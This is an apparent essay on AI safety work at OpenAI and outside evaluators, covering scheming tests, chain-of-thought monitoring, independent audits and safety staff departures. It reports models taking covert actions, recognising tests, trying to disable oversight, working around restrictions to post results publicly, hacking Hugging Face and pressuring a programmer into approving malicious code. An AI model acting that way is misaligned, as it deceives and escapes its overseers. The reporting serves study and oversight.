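In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, used deliberative alignment to try to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that they found covert actions in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short set of rules against deception before acting.

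| Test | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, in more than 180 test environments | o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, same environments | o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations resembling real ChatGPT use | Not stated | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Separate researchers built the test environments, so the models had not simply memorized them. But deception fell much less in the realistic conversations, and rare serious failures remained. The trained models had also become better at recognizing tests. When the researchers edited that recognition out of a model's reasoning, covert actions increased, so part of the improvement may have occurred because the models recognized they were being tested.

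Apollo led the evaluations and OpenAI led most of the training. Apollo could not have done its part with public access alone, because OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning from users. OpenAI gave Apollo limited access to that reasoning during the project. The research therefore needed OpenAI's cooperation, but it did not require Apollo's staff to work for a frontier company.

### Testing each other's models

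In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. According to OpenAI, the tests included some from its work with Apollo.

OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed developers' instructions well when users made conflicting requests, but were more vulnerable to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of factual questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic judged o3 at least as well behaved as its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with simulated misuse.

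The companies were testing models that anyone could buy, so a government institute could have run the same tests if given models with the same relaxed safeguards. Being a frontier developer helped OpenAI because it could offer Anthropic something in return, and each company had reason to treat the other fairly. In this small example, the two had leverage over each other as equals, and neither needed to be ahead.

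### Reading a model's reasoning

The Apollo study depended on being able to read and trust a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while it reasons. Pachocki describes monitoring this text as OpenAI's main way of checking whether its alignment methods work. If training rewards only the result and never judges the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. He says OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users mainly so that it would never come under pressure to tidy up the text, and secondarily to keep competitors from training on it. Deliberative alignment does not fit neatly with leaving the reasoning alone during training, since one of its stages trains models on written reasoning.

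Hiding the reasoning also kept outsiders from studying it, so OpenAI's advantage in this research came partly from its own secrecy. Publishing its tests has made up for some of that. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations in 24 environments for monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. Guan, Wang and colleagues describe three types of evaluation in *Monitoring Monitorability*. One adds something to a model's input, such as a hint, and checks whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the addition influenced the answer. Another checks whether the reasoning shows the steps a task requires, and a third checks whether it reveals a property of the answer, such as being harmful. They found that monitors catch much more when they read the reasoning than when they see only actions and answers.

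OpenAI later published much of the data and code so that rivals could report their own scores, though some of the tests use private data. It also added results for older models to those models' system cards. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) used the tests to compare two of Google's open models, and *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six of the tests on 12 models. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) found a flaw in one of the measures. A model might have given the same answer without the hint, so a higher score does not always mean that the monitor has become better at spotting the hint's influence.

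Other developers have been slower to report comparable results. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposed five disclosures, including outside access to the reasoning and the share of harmful behavior that monitors miss. It found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each left out at least one of the five, although at least one company had reported each item. Because the companies mostly use private tests, outsiders cannot easily check the results or compare developers.

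Monitoring models' chains of thought is becoming less effective. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' limited control over their reasoning as reassuring. By September, GPT-6 Astra could control its reasoning far better than its predecessor. Pachocki gives two further reasons for the decline: models can do more without writing anything down, and their reasoning increasingly mixes with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have reported similar difficulties.

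Good monitoring research also doesn't protect anyone unless the monitor is running. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI said its monitoring would probably have caught them if it had been on, according to Davies and Bearman.

### The papers of 2026

Two of OpenAI's publications from 2026 show the difference between research that needs the newest model and research that mostly needs a strong one.

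OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. During limited use inside the company, the model persistently worked around restrictions that had stopped earlier models. In one case, it was supposed to report a result only on the company's internal chat, but it got past its restrictions and posted the result publicly. OpenAI withdrew the post, but other people had already begun using the technique in it.

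OpenAI's tests had missed this behavior. The company paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. When OpenAI replayed earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behavior, and the company judged what they missed to be minor. Only the model's developer could have done this work at that point. But OpenAI had created the danger it was studying, so the lessons mainly help other companies that were about to build something similar.

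*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) tested whether good behavior spreads from one subject to another. Earlier research had shown that bad behavior does, since models trained to write insecure code can start giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects. The team mixed a small amount of training in traits such as honesty and openness to correction into an otherwise ordinary training run. The model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations than one trained with the same computing power but without the extra data. Training for good behavior only in health conversations also reduced deception in other fields.

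The model was harder to push into bad behavior with hostile prompts. It also resisted harmful retraining, but the comparison model in that test had not undergone reinforcement learning, so the extra data may not fully explain the result. Using OpenAI's own training mixture made the experiment realistic, but an outside group could test the idea on an open model. Outsiders had discovered the spread of bad behavior by retraining GPT-4o through OpenAI's public service.

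In the same year, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which funds independent research. OpenAI also began to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training. thezvi welcomed this change but doubted that OpenAI could solve alignment by treating it as ordinary engineering.

### Leading models and borrowed ones

OpenAI's argument is strongest for methods that fail on weaker models. Christiano tried RLHF on a language model in mid-2017, and the results were not promising enough to pursue. He had also expected debate and similar methods to start working on a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. But he concluded from this that safety researchers could have waited for others to build the stronger models and meanwhile worked on methods that suited smaller ones.

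OpenAI started several of these lines of research, though it shares credit for RLHF with DeepMind and earlier academics. Rivals clearly copied RLHF but have copied the monitorability tests much less, even though OpenAI made them easy to copy.

RLHF is poor evidence that OpenAI would accept a commercial loss for safety, because customers preferred the models trained with it. In a harder case, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was more difficult to monitor and released it anyway, which led Davies and Bearman to doubt that reputational pressure alone can preserve monitorability. OpenAI did give up some use of its best system when it paused the long-running model, but only internally and for a limited time.

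Without OpenAI, RLHF for language models would probably have arrived somewhat later, and deliberative alignment perhaps only months later, once others had reasoning models. But nobody outside the company could have given the warnings about its unreleased models. Outside researchers could take over more of this work if they had earlier access to the models. Davies and Bearman recommend placing independent evaluators inside the companies, where they could read a model's full reasoning without building a rival model.

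## Influence on AI safety without a frontier model

In October 2026 six employees of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Charter's sentence mentions only building the most capable systems and advocating for policy and safety, so it does not cover METR, which builds no frontier models but does much more than advocate. Several organizations without a frontier model have changed how AI companies behave, but most needed something from those companies.

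### Measuring models from outside

METR could do most of its best-known work with AI models that anyone could pay to use. In March 2025 it published a way of measuring models by the length of the tasks they can do. METR timed skilled people on software tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and estimated each model's "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds on about half the tasks that take a person an hour. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

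Companies now use the measure themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, on how far AI is speeding up AI development, cites it first among its evidence from outside the company. Anthropic also tracks its own models with an adapted version of the Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a small research institute that builds no frontier models either. Neither measure makes a model safer, but people arguing about whether AI is advancing too fast need a common way to measure its progress.

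### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic's research depended far more on the company. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

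In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. The uncertainty was large. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), but METR got only 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

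Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is a plausible cause. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) pointed out that in a private version seen by METR, the company thought it plausible that the true speedup was more than twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

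Five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR may have been partly responsible for the timing. But *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic had already written that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so the announcement was probably coming anyway. METR more clearly affected people outside the company, who got an independent estimate of something only Anthropic could measure and learned that Anthropic's public statement had been more reassuring than its private one.

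Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, added that METR had restricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but it acknowledged that criticizing the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

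So far METR does not seem to have lost its access to Anthropic by criticizing the company. In May METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small and loosely worded staff survey. Three months later Anthropic gave METR access for the longer study. Anthropic deserves credit for that, though it was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had reason to look open.

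Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study, had argued in September that a verdict from a trusted evaluator isn't enough. She wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that published evidence lets rival companies copy each other's safety methods, outside scientists join the argument, and everyone judge whether the evaluators are any good. The Anthropic study falls short of that standard because readers have to take METR's word on its central question.

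### Why companies let outsiders in

METR has also had access to several companies' internal models at once, which no developer can get. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test these models and read their chains of thought for its first Frontier Risk Report. Each company could decide which of its non-public evidence METR published, but had no editorial control over the report. OpenAI and Anthropic had much less access when they tested each other's models in 2025, since they worked only on public ones. Having no frontier model is an advantage here, because a company will show a nonprofit things it would not show a competitor.

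Groups without a frontier model have influenced OpenAI too. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks inside the company attacking the system that monitors its AI agents, and found weaknesses in it. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. METR later investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

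Apollo Research, based in London, gained its influence by testing models for scheming, a danger people had discussed for years, mostly in theory. In December 2024 it published tests in which five of six frontier models schemed to achieve a goal Apollo had given them, for instance by trying to switch off a mechanism meant to oversee them. OpenAI included Apollo's results in its system card for o1. In spring 2025, Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release that version because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card and said it had largely fixed the problem in later versions.

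That is strong influence for a small organization, but Apollo needed Anthropic's permission to test the early version and its cooperation to make the advice public. Apollo also depended on OpenAI in their joint study, because OpenAI chose how much of its models' reasoning Apollo could read.

The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded and government-backed, but it still relies on developers to volunteer their models for testing. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute, raising fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Later that month, a parliamentary committee summoned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to an urgent hearing on AI safety (Koopman, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow*). On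 3 December a minister told MPs that the institute "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment". He mentioned strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, but did not say whether any had refused a test (UK Parliament, 2026, *USA*).

Some of the institute's influence doesn't depend on early access. It gives away Inspect, software for running AI evaluations that METR and Apollo both adopted. It also set up The Alignment Project, a research fund that OpenAI later supported even though the institute had never built a frontier model. Outside testing also has risks. During one of the institute's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code, though the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

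### Signatures and laws

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is the nearest thing to a test of what advocacy alone can achieve. Its hundreds of signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of the three leading developers: Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

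Two months earlier another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter asking all developers to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not, and no leading company paused. The extinction statement had far fewer signatures, but governments took it much more seriously. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it that September in her annual address to the European Parliament.

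News coverage emphasized that the people warning about AI were the people building it. Altman's signature mattered because OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and a purely academic list would have been easier to ignore. Among these cases, this is the best evidence for the Charter. But a nonprofit wrote the one-sentence statement and collected the signatures, and Hassabis and Amodei could have had the same effect without Altman. The statement also contained no request that would have burdened a company, which helps explain why all three signed. It made the subject respectable for officials to discuss, but it is hard to name a rule that resulted from it.

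Legislators can act without companies' agreement. Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores in New York got SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed although large parts of the industry opposed the bills or tried to weaken them. After vetoing Wiener's first bill, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics to advise him on frontier AI, and Wiener drew on their report for SB 53. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, co-sponsored that bill. Policy advocacy therefore helped produce binding rules. Companies still influenced the laws, both by opposing stricter versions and through the larger developers' existing practices, which the legal duties closely follow.

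### Can law replace goodwill?

Neither state law gives outside evaluators a right to enter a company. A dispute in Britain over METR's report shows what happens without that right. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) explained that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work.

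Anthropic's reason for withholding the report is partly about safety, since helping every rival automate its research would speed up the race. It is a much better argument against publishing the report than against showing it to a few legislators in confidence. Byrne (2026) made that point in a reply the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety.

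Commons committees can formally demand papers, but in practice they have almost no way to punish a refusal, least of all by an American company. The US Congress has more power. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post on the thezvi blog, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the study and urged Congress to subpoena the full report and whatever else the company knows.

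The EU has gone furthest in legislating on AI safety. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue. METR provides the office with technical assistance, so European evaluators could have both METR's expertise and a legal right of access. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies.

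A legal right is still a poor substitute for some of what METR got at Anthropic. METR's staff had to interpret ambiguous data with help from the researchers who produced it, and those researchers would probably say much less with lawyers present. Evidence that a regulator compels a company to provide may also be kept from the public. The law could do the most good where evaluators are weakest, by settling whether a company can refuse a test or cancel part of one, and who decides on redactions. At present, the company being evaluated controls all three.

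Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it gives independent evaluators access because it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to its safety work. It also cited its pledge under the White House accord. Goodwill and political pressure are already hard to separate, and a company that expects a law has an incentive to show that voluntary access works.

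### If OpenAI had remained a research and advocacy body

Suppose that after GPT-2 OpenAI had stopped training frontier models, and had spent its money on studying other developers' systems and on policy work.

OpenAI would have made some of its contributions to AI safety without a frontier model. Its 2017 research on human feedback didn't need one, and the staged release of GPT-2 was already under way. OpenAI could have used other developers' models to study how weak supervisors train stronger models. Altman could still have called for licenses and audits, though a Senate subcommittee might have taken longer to invite him to testify.

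More of OpenAI's influence on AI safety would have passed to other organizations. DeepMind had co-written the 2017 work on human feedback and could have applied the method to language models. Google and Meta had already proposed the documents that system cards draw on, and METR could have proposed safety frameworks to other companies. Governments got their warning about AI hacking from Anthropic's Mythos before they got one from Astra. But Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3 at OpenAI, and without that experience they might never have started a frontier company. Google would then have had to do much of what OpenAI did for safety, with less competition and perhaps less reason to explain its decisions.

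Without a frontier model, OpenAI could not have published its findings on its own unreleased models, such as the long-running one that got around its restrictions. METR's founders would not have had their early practice testing GPT-4. But the models that OpenAI warned about would not have existed either, or would have appeared later at another company. Without ChatGPT, there would also have been much less of the public alarm that made officials receptive in 2023. People working on AI safety would have had more time but a smaller audience, and it isn't obvious that this would have been worse.

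### The strong and the weak reading

Organizations can be effective without being at the frontier, contrary to the strong reading of the Charter. METR changed how the industry measures its models, Apollo made testing for a theoretical danger routine, and two state legislators bound every large developer to rules that most developers had not asked for. A defender of the Charter could correctly answer that none of this was advocacy alone. Advocacy by itself achieved least in these cases, and became more effective when someone added technical evidence or legal power, neither of which requires building a frontier model.

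A place at the frontier helps in two ways. A developer sees the dangers of its own new models before anyone else can, and its leaders' warnings get attention because they seem to go against the company's interests. Both advantages are narrower than they look. OpenAI's position gives it a view of only its own models, while METR has examined models from four companies. Outside evaluators do need at least one frontier company that is willing to give them access, and in the second half of 2026 Anthropic did so more fully than OpenAI. If governments make such access compulsory, evaluators will no longer depend on any company's goodwill, which will weaken this part of the case for having a safety-minded developer at the frontier.

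## Departures and dismissals of safety staff

A developer sees the dangers of its own new models first, but this helps safety only if people inside the company look for those dangers and can act on what they find. The Charter's argument assumes that OpenAI has such people. They have to use its computing power, unreleased models and access to officials to do research, give warnings and delay launches. They also need authority, since a researcher who finds a flaw but cannot postpone a release depends on the company's leaders to do it.

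Many of OpenAI's best-known safety staff left while it was ahead, although one argument for staying at the frontier is that the best researchers would leave a company that fell behind.

### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left at the end of 2020, about six months after the company introduced GPT-3. His sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy, left around the same time, as did the policy director Jack Clark and several of the researchers who had built GPT-3. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei later denied that he left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said that arguing with someone else's vision from inside a company was unproductive, and that it was better to leave with people he trusted and pursue his own.

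The OpenAI staff who left to found Anthropic were senior and had influence within the company. Amodei, a vice president who directed much of OpenAI's research, concluded that he would have more effect elsewhere. His conclusion is evidence against the Charter's second premise, that the company would use its influence for safety, at least as he saw it. But the group accepted the first premise, that influence over safety requires being at the frontier, because Anthropic went on to build frontier models itself.

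### Superalignment and the promised computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

OpenAI's promise of 20 percent applied only to the computing power it already had in 2023, and the company was quickly buying more. If its total grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2 percent. People familiar with the team told reporters in 2024 that it never received even the promised amount.

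Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. Leike said his team had struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that three colleagues, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, had left earlier that year.

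That summer a group of senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honor the 20 percent pledge, according to CryptoSlate's *US lawmakers demand clarity on OpenAI safety practices in joint letter*. The letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, also asked whether OpenAI followed the ban on retaliation that it imposes on its suppliers. Altman replied publicly that the company was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. This differed from the original pledge, which was for research on a problem with no immediate commercial use, because it could include work OpenAI had to do anyway, such as filtering ChatGPT's output and testing products before launch.

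OpenAI's employees have had great power over the company once, in November 2023, after the nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back, and he returned within five days. Three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats, which Kokotajlo later cited to Fortune (2024) as part of his disillusionment. A threat to resign works when nearly everyone makes it together, and safety researchers who leave one or two at a time have far less leverage.

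### Four teams in 27 months

Superalignment was the first of four teams with a safety or mission role that OpenAI closed between May 2024 and August 2026.

| Team | Closed | Its job | What happened to the work or staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Controlling AI much smarter than people | Moved to other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Moved to other departments |
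| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | Members took other roles |
| Preparedness | August 2026 | Assessing catastrophic risks | Other groups took over its duties |

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team closed when its head, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at the company. According to Fortune (2024), he said OpenAI had increasingly limited what he could publish. He also expected to be more persuasive at a nonprofit, because warnings about AI are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry". The Charter is based on the opposite assumption, that being at the frontier makes a warning more effective. Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for AGI, and that the world was not ready either.

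Mission Alignment had only six or seven members, and OpenAI described its closure as part of routine reorganization. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist and left in July.

The closure of the Preparedness team matters more because that team had to apply the company's safety framework. It had already changed leaders several times. In July 2024 OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the following spring, and a spokesperson said the work was spread across several teams. OpenAI hired a new head from Anthropic in early 2026 and dissolved the team about six months later. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) linked the decision to worries about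 weaker oversight as the company prepared to go public.

A month before that, Johannes Heidecke left after two years as head of safety systems, the group responsible for much of the testing and alignment of OpenAI's models. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in a new position as vice president of research and safety. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organization under a research leader.

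A reasonable argument for this arrangement is that researchers who work alongside the people training a model can change the training itself. A separate safety team may first see the model when it is nearly finished, and by then the easiest fix is often to add a filter. But the manager who hears a safety objection is also responsible for research progress, and may have reasons to play the objection down.

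OpenAI has stopped at least one launch since it moved safety under research. In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Outsiders cannot know whether a separate safety team would have acted sooner.

### The dismissals of October 2026

News broke on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, were researchers who had worked on the company's investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's separate inquiry. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

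OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not publish the details.

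The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking concerns to the press about how hard Astra was to monitor, and denied doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end METR's work or restrict outside auditors, and wrote that current employees were now "afraid to speak". Balesni said OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

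They say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, but nobody did. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not connect the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

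Later in the month, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that the company suspected them of passing on model designs. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether he had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026).

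OpenAI had real reasons to be strict. Details of how it builds a model like Astra could help competitors or hostile governments build one sooner, so leaking them would harm safety as well as profits. Tensions were also high because police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. And a company cannot check what deleted messages said. But many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, so finding that someone used them reveals very little about what they wrote.

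The two accounts could both be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule in the course of safety work, and OpenAI may have enforced it more harshly than it would have against people it found less troublesome. Judging the accounts requires knowing what information the researchers shared and how the company treated similar breaches by other staff. After leaving OpenAI, Achiam wrote that whether such damaging action was justified depended crucially on the kind of information, though he did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026).

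In an earlier case in 2024, OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, a co-author of the study of weak supervisors and strong models, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a document on safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after checking it for anything sensitive. Balesni likewise said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Safety research often depends on such exchanges, and unclear rules about what staff may share discourage them even if every dismissal was fair, because employees who do not know what the three dismissed employees did wrong can only be safe by talking to outsiders less.

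In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed sexual content in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denied (Landymore, *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*).

### A resignation over launches

David Robinson resigned around the time of the October dismissals, though nobody has reported a connection. He had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve launches, so he knew well how OpenAI's written rules worked in practice. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the problem was the company's culture more than any missing rule.

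He criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems, finding problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this method had worked well for OpenAI but "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes the essay). He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but thought that rushing from one launch to the next left them too little time to be careful.

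OpenAI answered that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address several of the failures Robinson described, but not the pace of launches, which he saw as their cause.

If Robinson is right, the departures result partly from OpenAI's position at the frontier. Keeping pace with rivals requires frequent launches, and these wear out the people who are supposed to make that position useful for safety or lead the company to overrule them. For example, the House Democrats' letter cites a New York Times report that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied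 that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

### Ordinary turnover

Some of these exits need no special explanation. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that his two-year leave from his university was due to end in 2024 anyway. Robinson described himself as one of the company's longest-serving employees after three and a half years, which shows how quickly OpenAI had grown and how many earlier staff had left. Rivals lose senior staff too, as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all did in one week of February 2026. Those who left included the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, who warned that "the world is in peril" (Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026)).

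Money also affects who leaves and when. After Robinson's essay, some people online demanded that anyone who quits an AI company on principle disclose how much stock they have sold. Shares worth millions do make it easier to resign, but they have no bearing on whether the criticism is correct. But until May 2024, departing employees risked losing their shares under OpenAI's exit agreements if they criticized the company. The silence of people who left before then is therefore weak evidence that they were content.

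Turnover is a weaker explanation for how senior the departing staff were. Both leaders of Superalignment left in the same week, and the heads of AGI Readiness and safety systems followed within about two years. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, wrote in 2024 that OpenAI was arguably the best place for top researchers worried about AI risk, so their departures were hard to dismiss as office politics. This argument is good for people who gave up frontier work but weaker for Leike, who joined Anthropic within two weeks and lost little by moving.

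OpenAI could still do safety research after the departures. It published its work on deliberative alignment, scheming and monitorability after the Superalignment team had closed. The company may have lost more experience and independence than technical skill. New researchers can run the tests, but they may find it harder to tell the chief executive that a launch should be delayed.

### Where they went

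Former OpenAI staff now hold important positions throughout AI safety, and much of the outside testing that constrains OpenAI depends on them. Paul Christiano left in early 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked with Christiano at OpenAI, became chief scientist of the institute's UK counterpart. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher, founded METR.

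Others joined the public debate. In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized them for giving few details, perhaps because of those agreements. In Congress, Warren and Trahan cited the same warnings in a letter to Altman. Kokotajlo later led the writing of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that Vice President JD Vance said he had read. Brundage founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI, which OpenAI began supporting in 2026. Ezra Klein interviewed Robinson about his essay, as Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) mentions.

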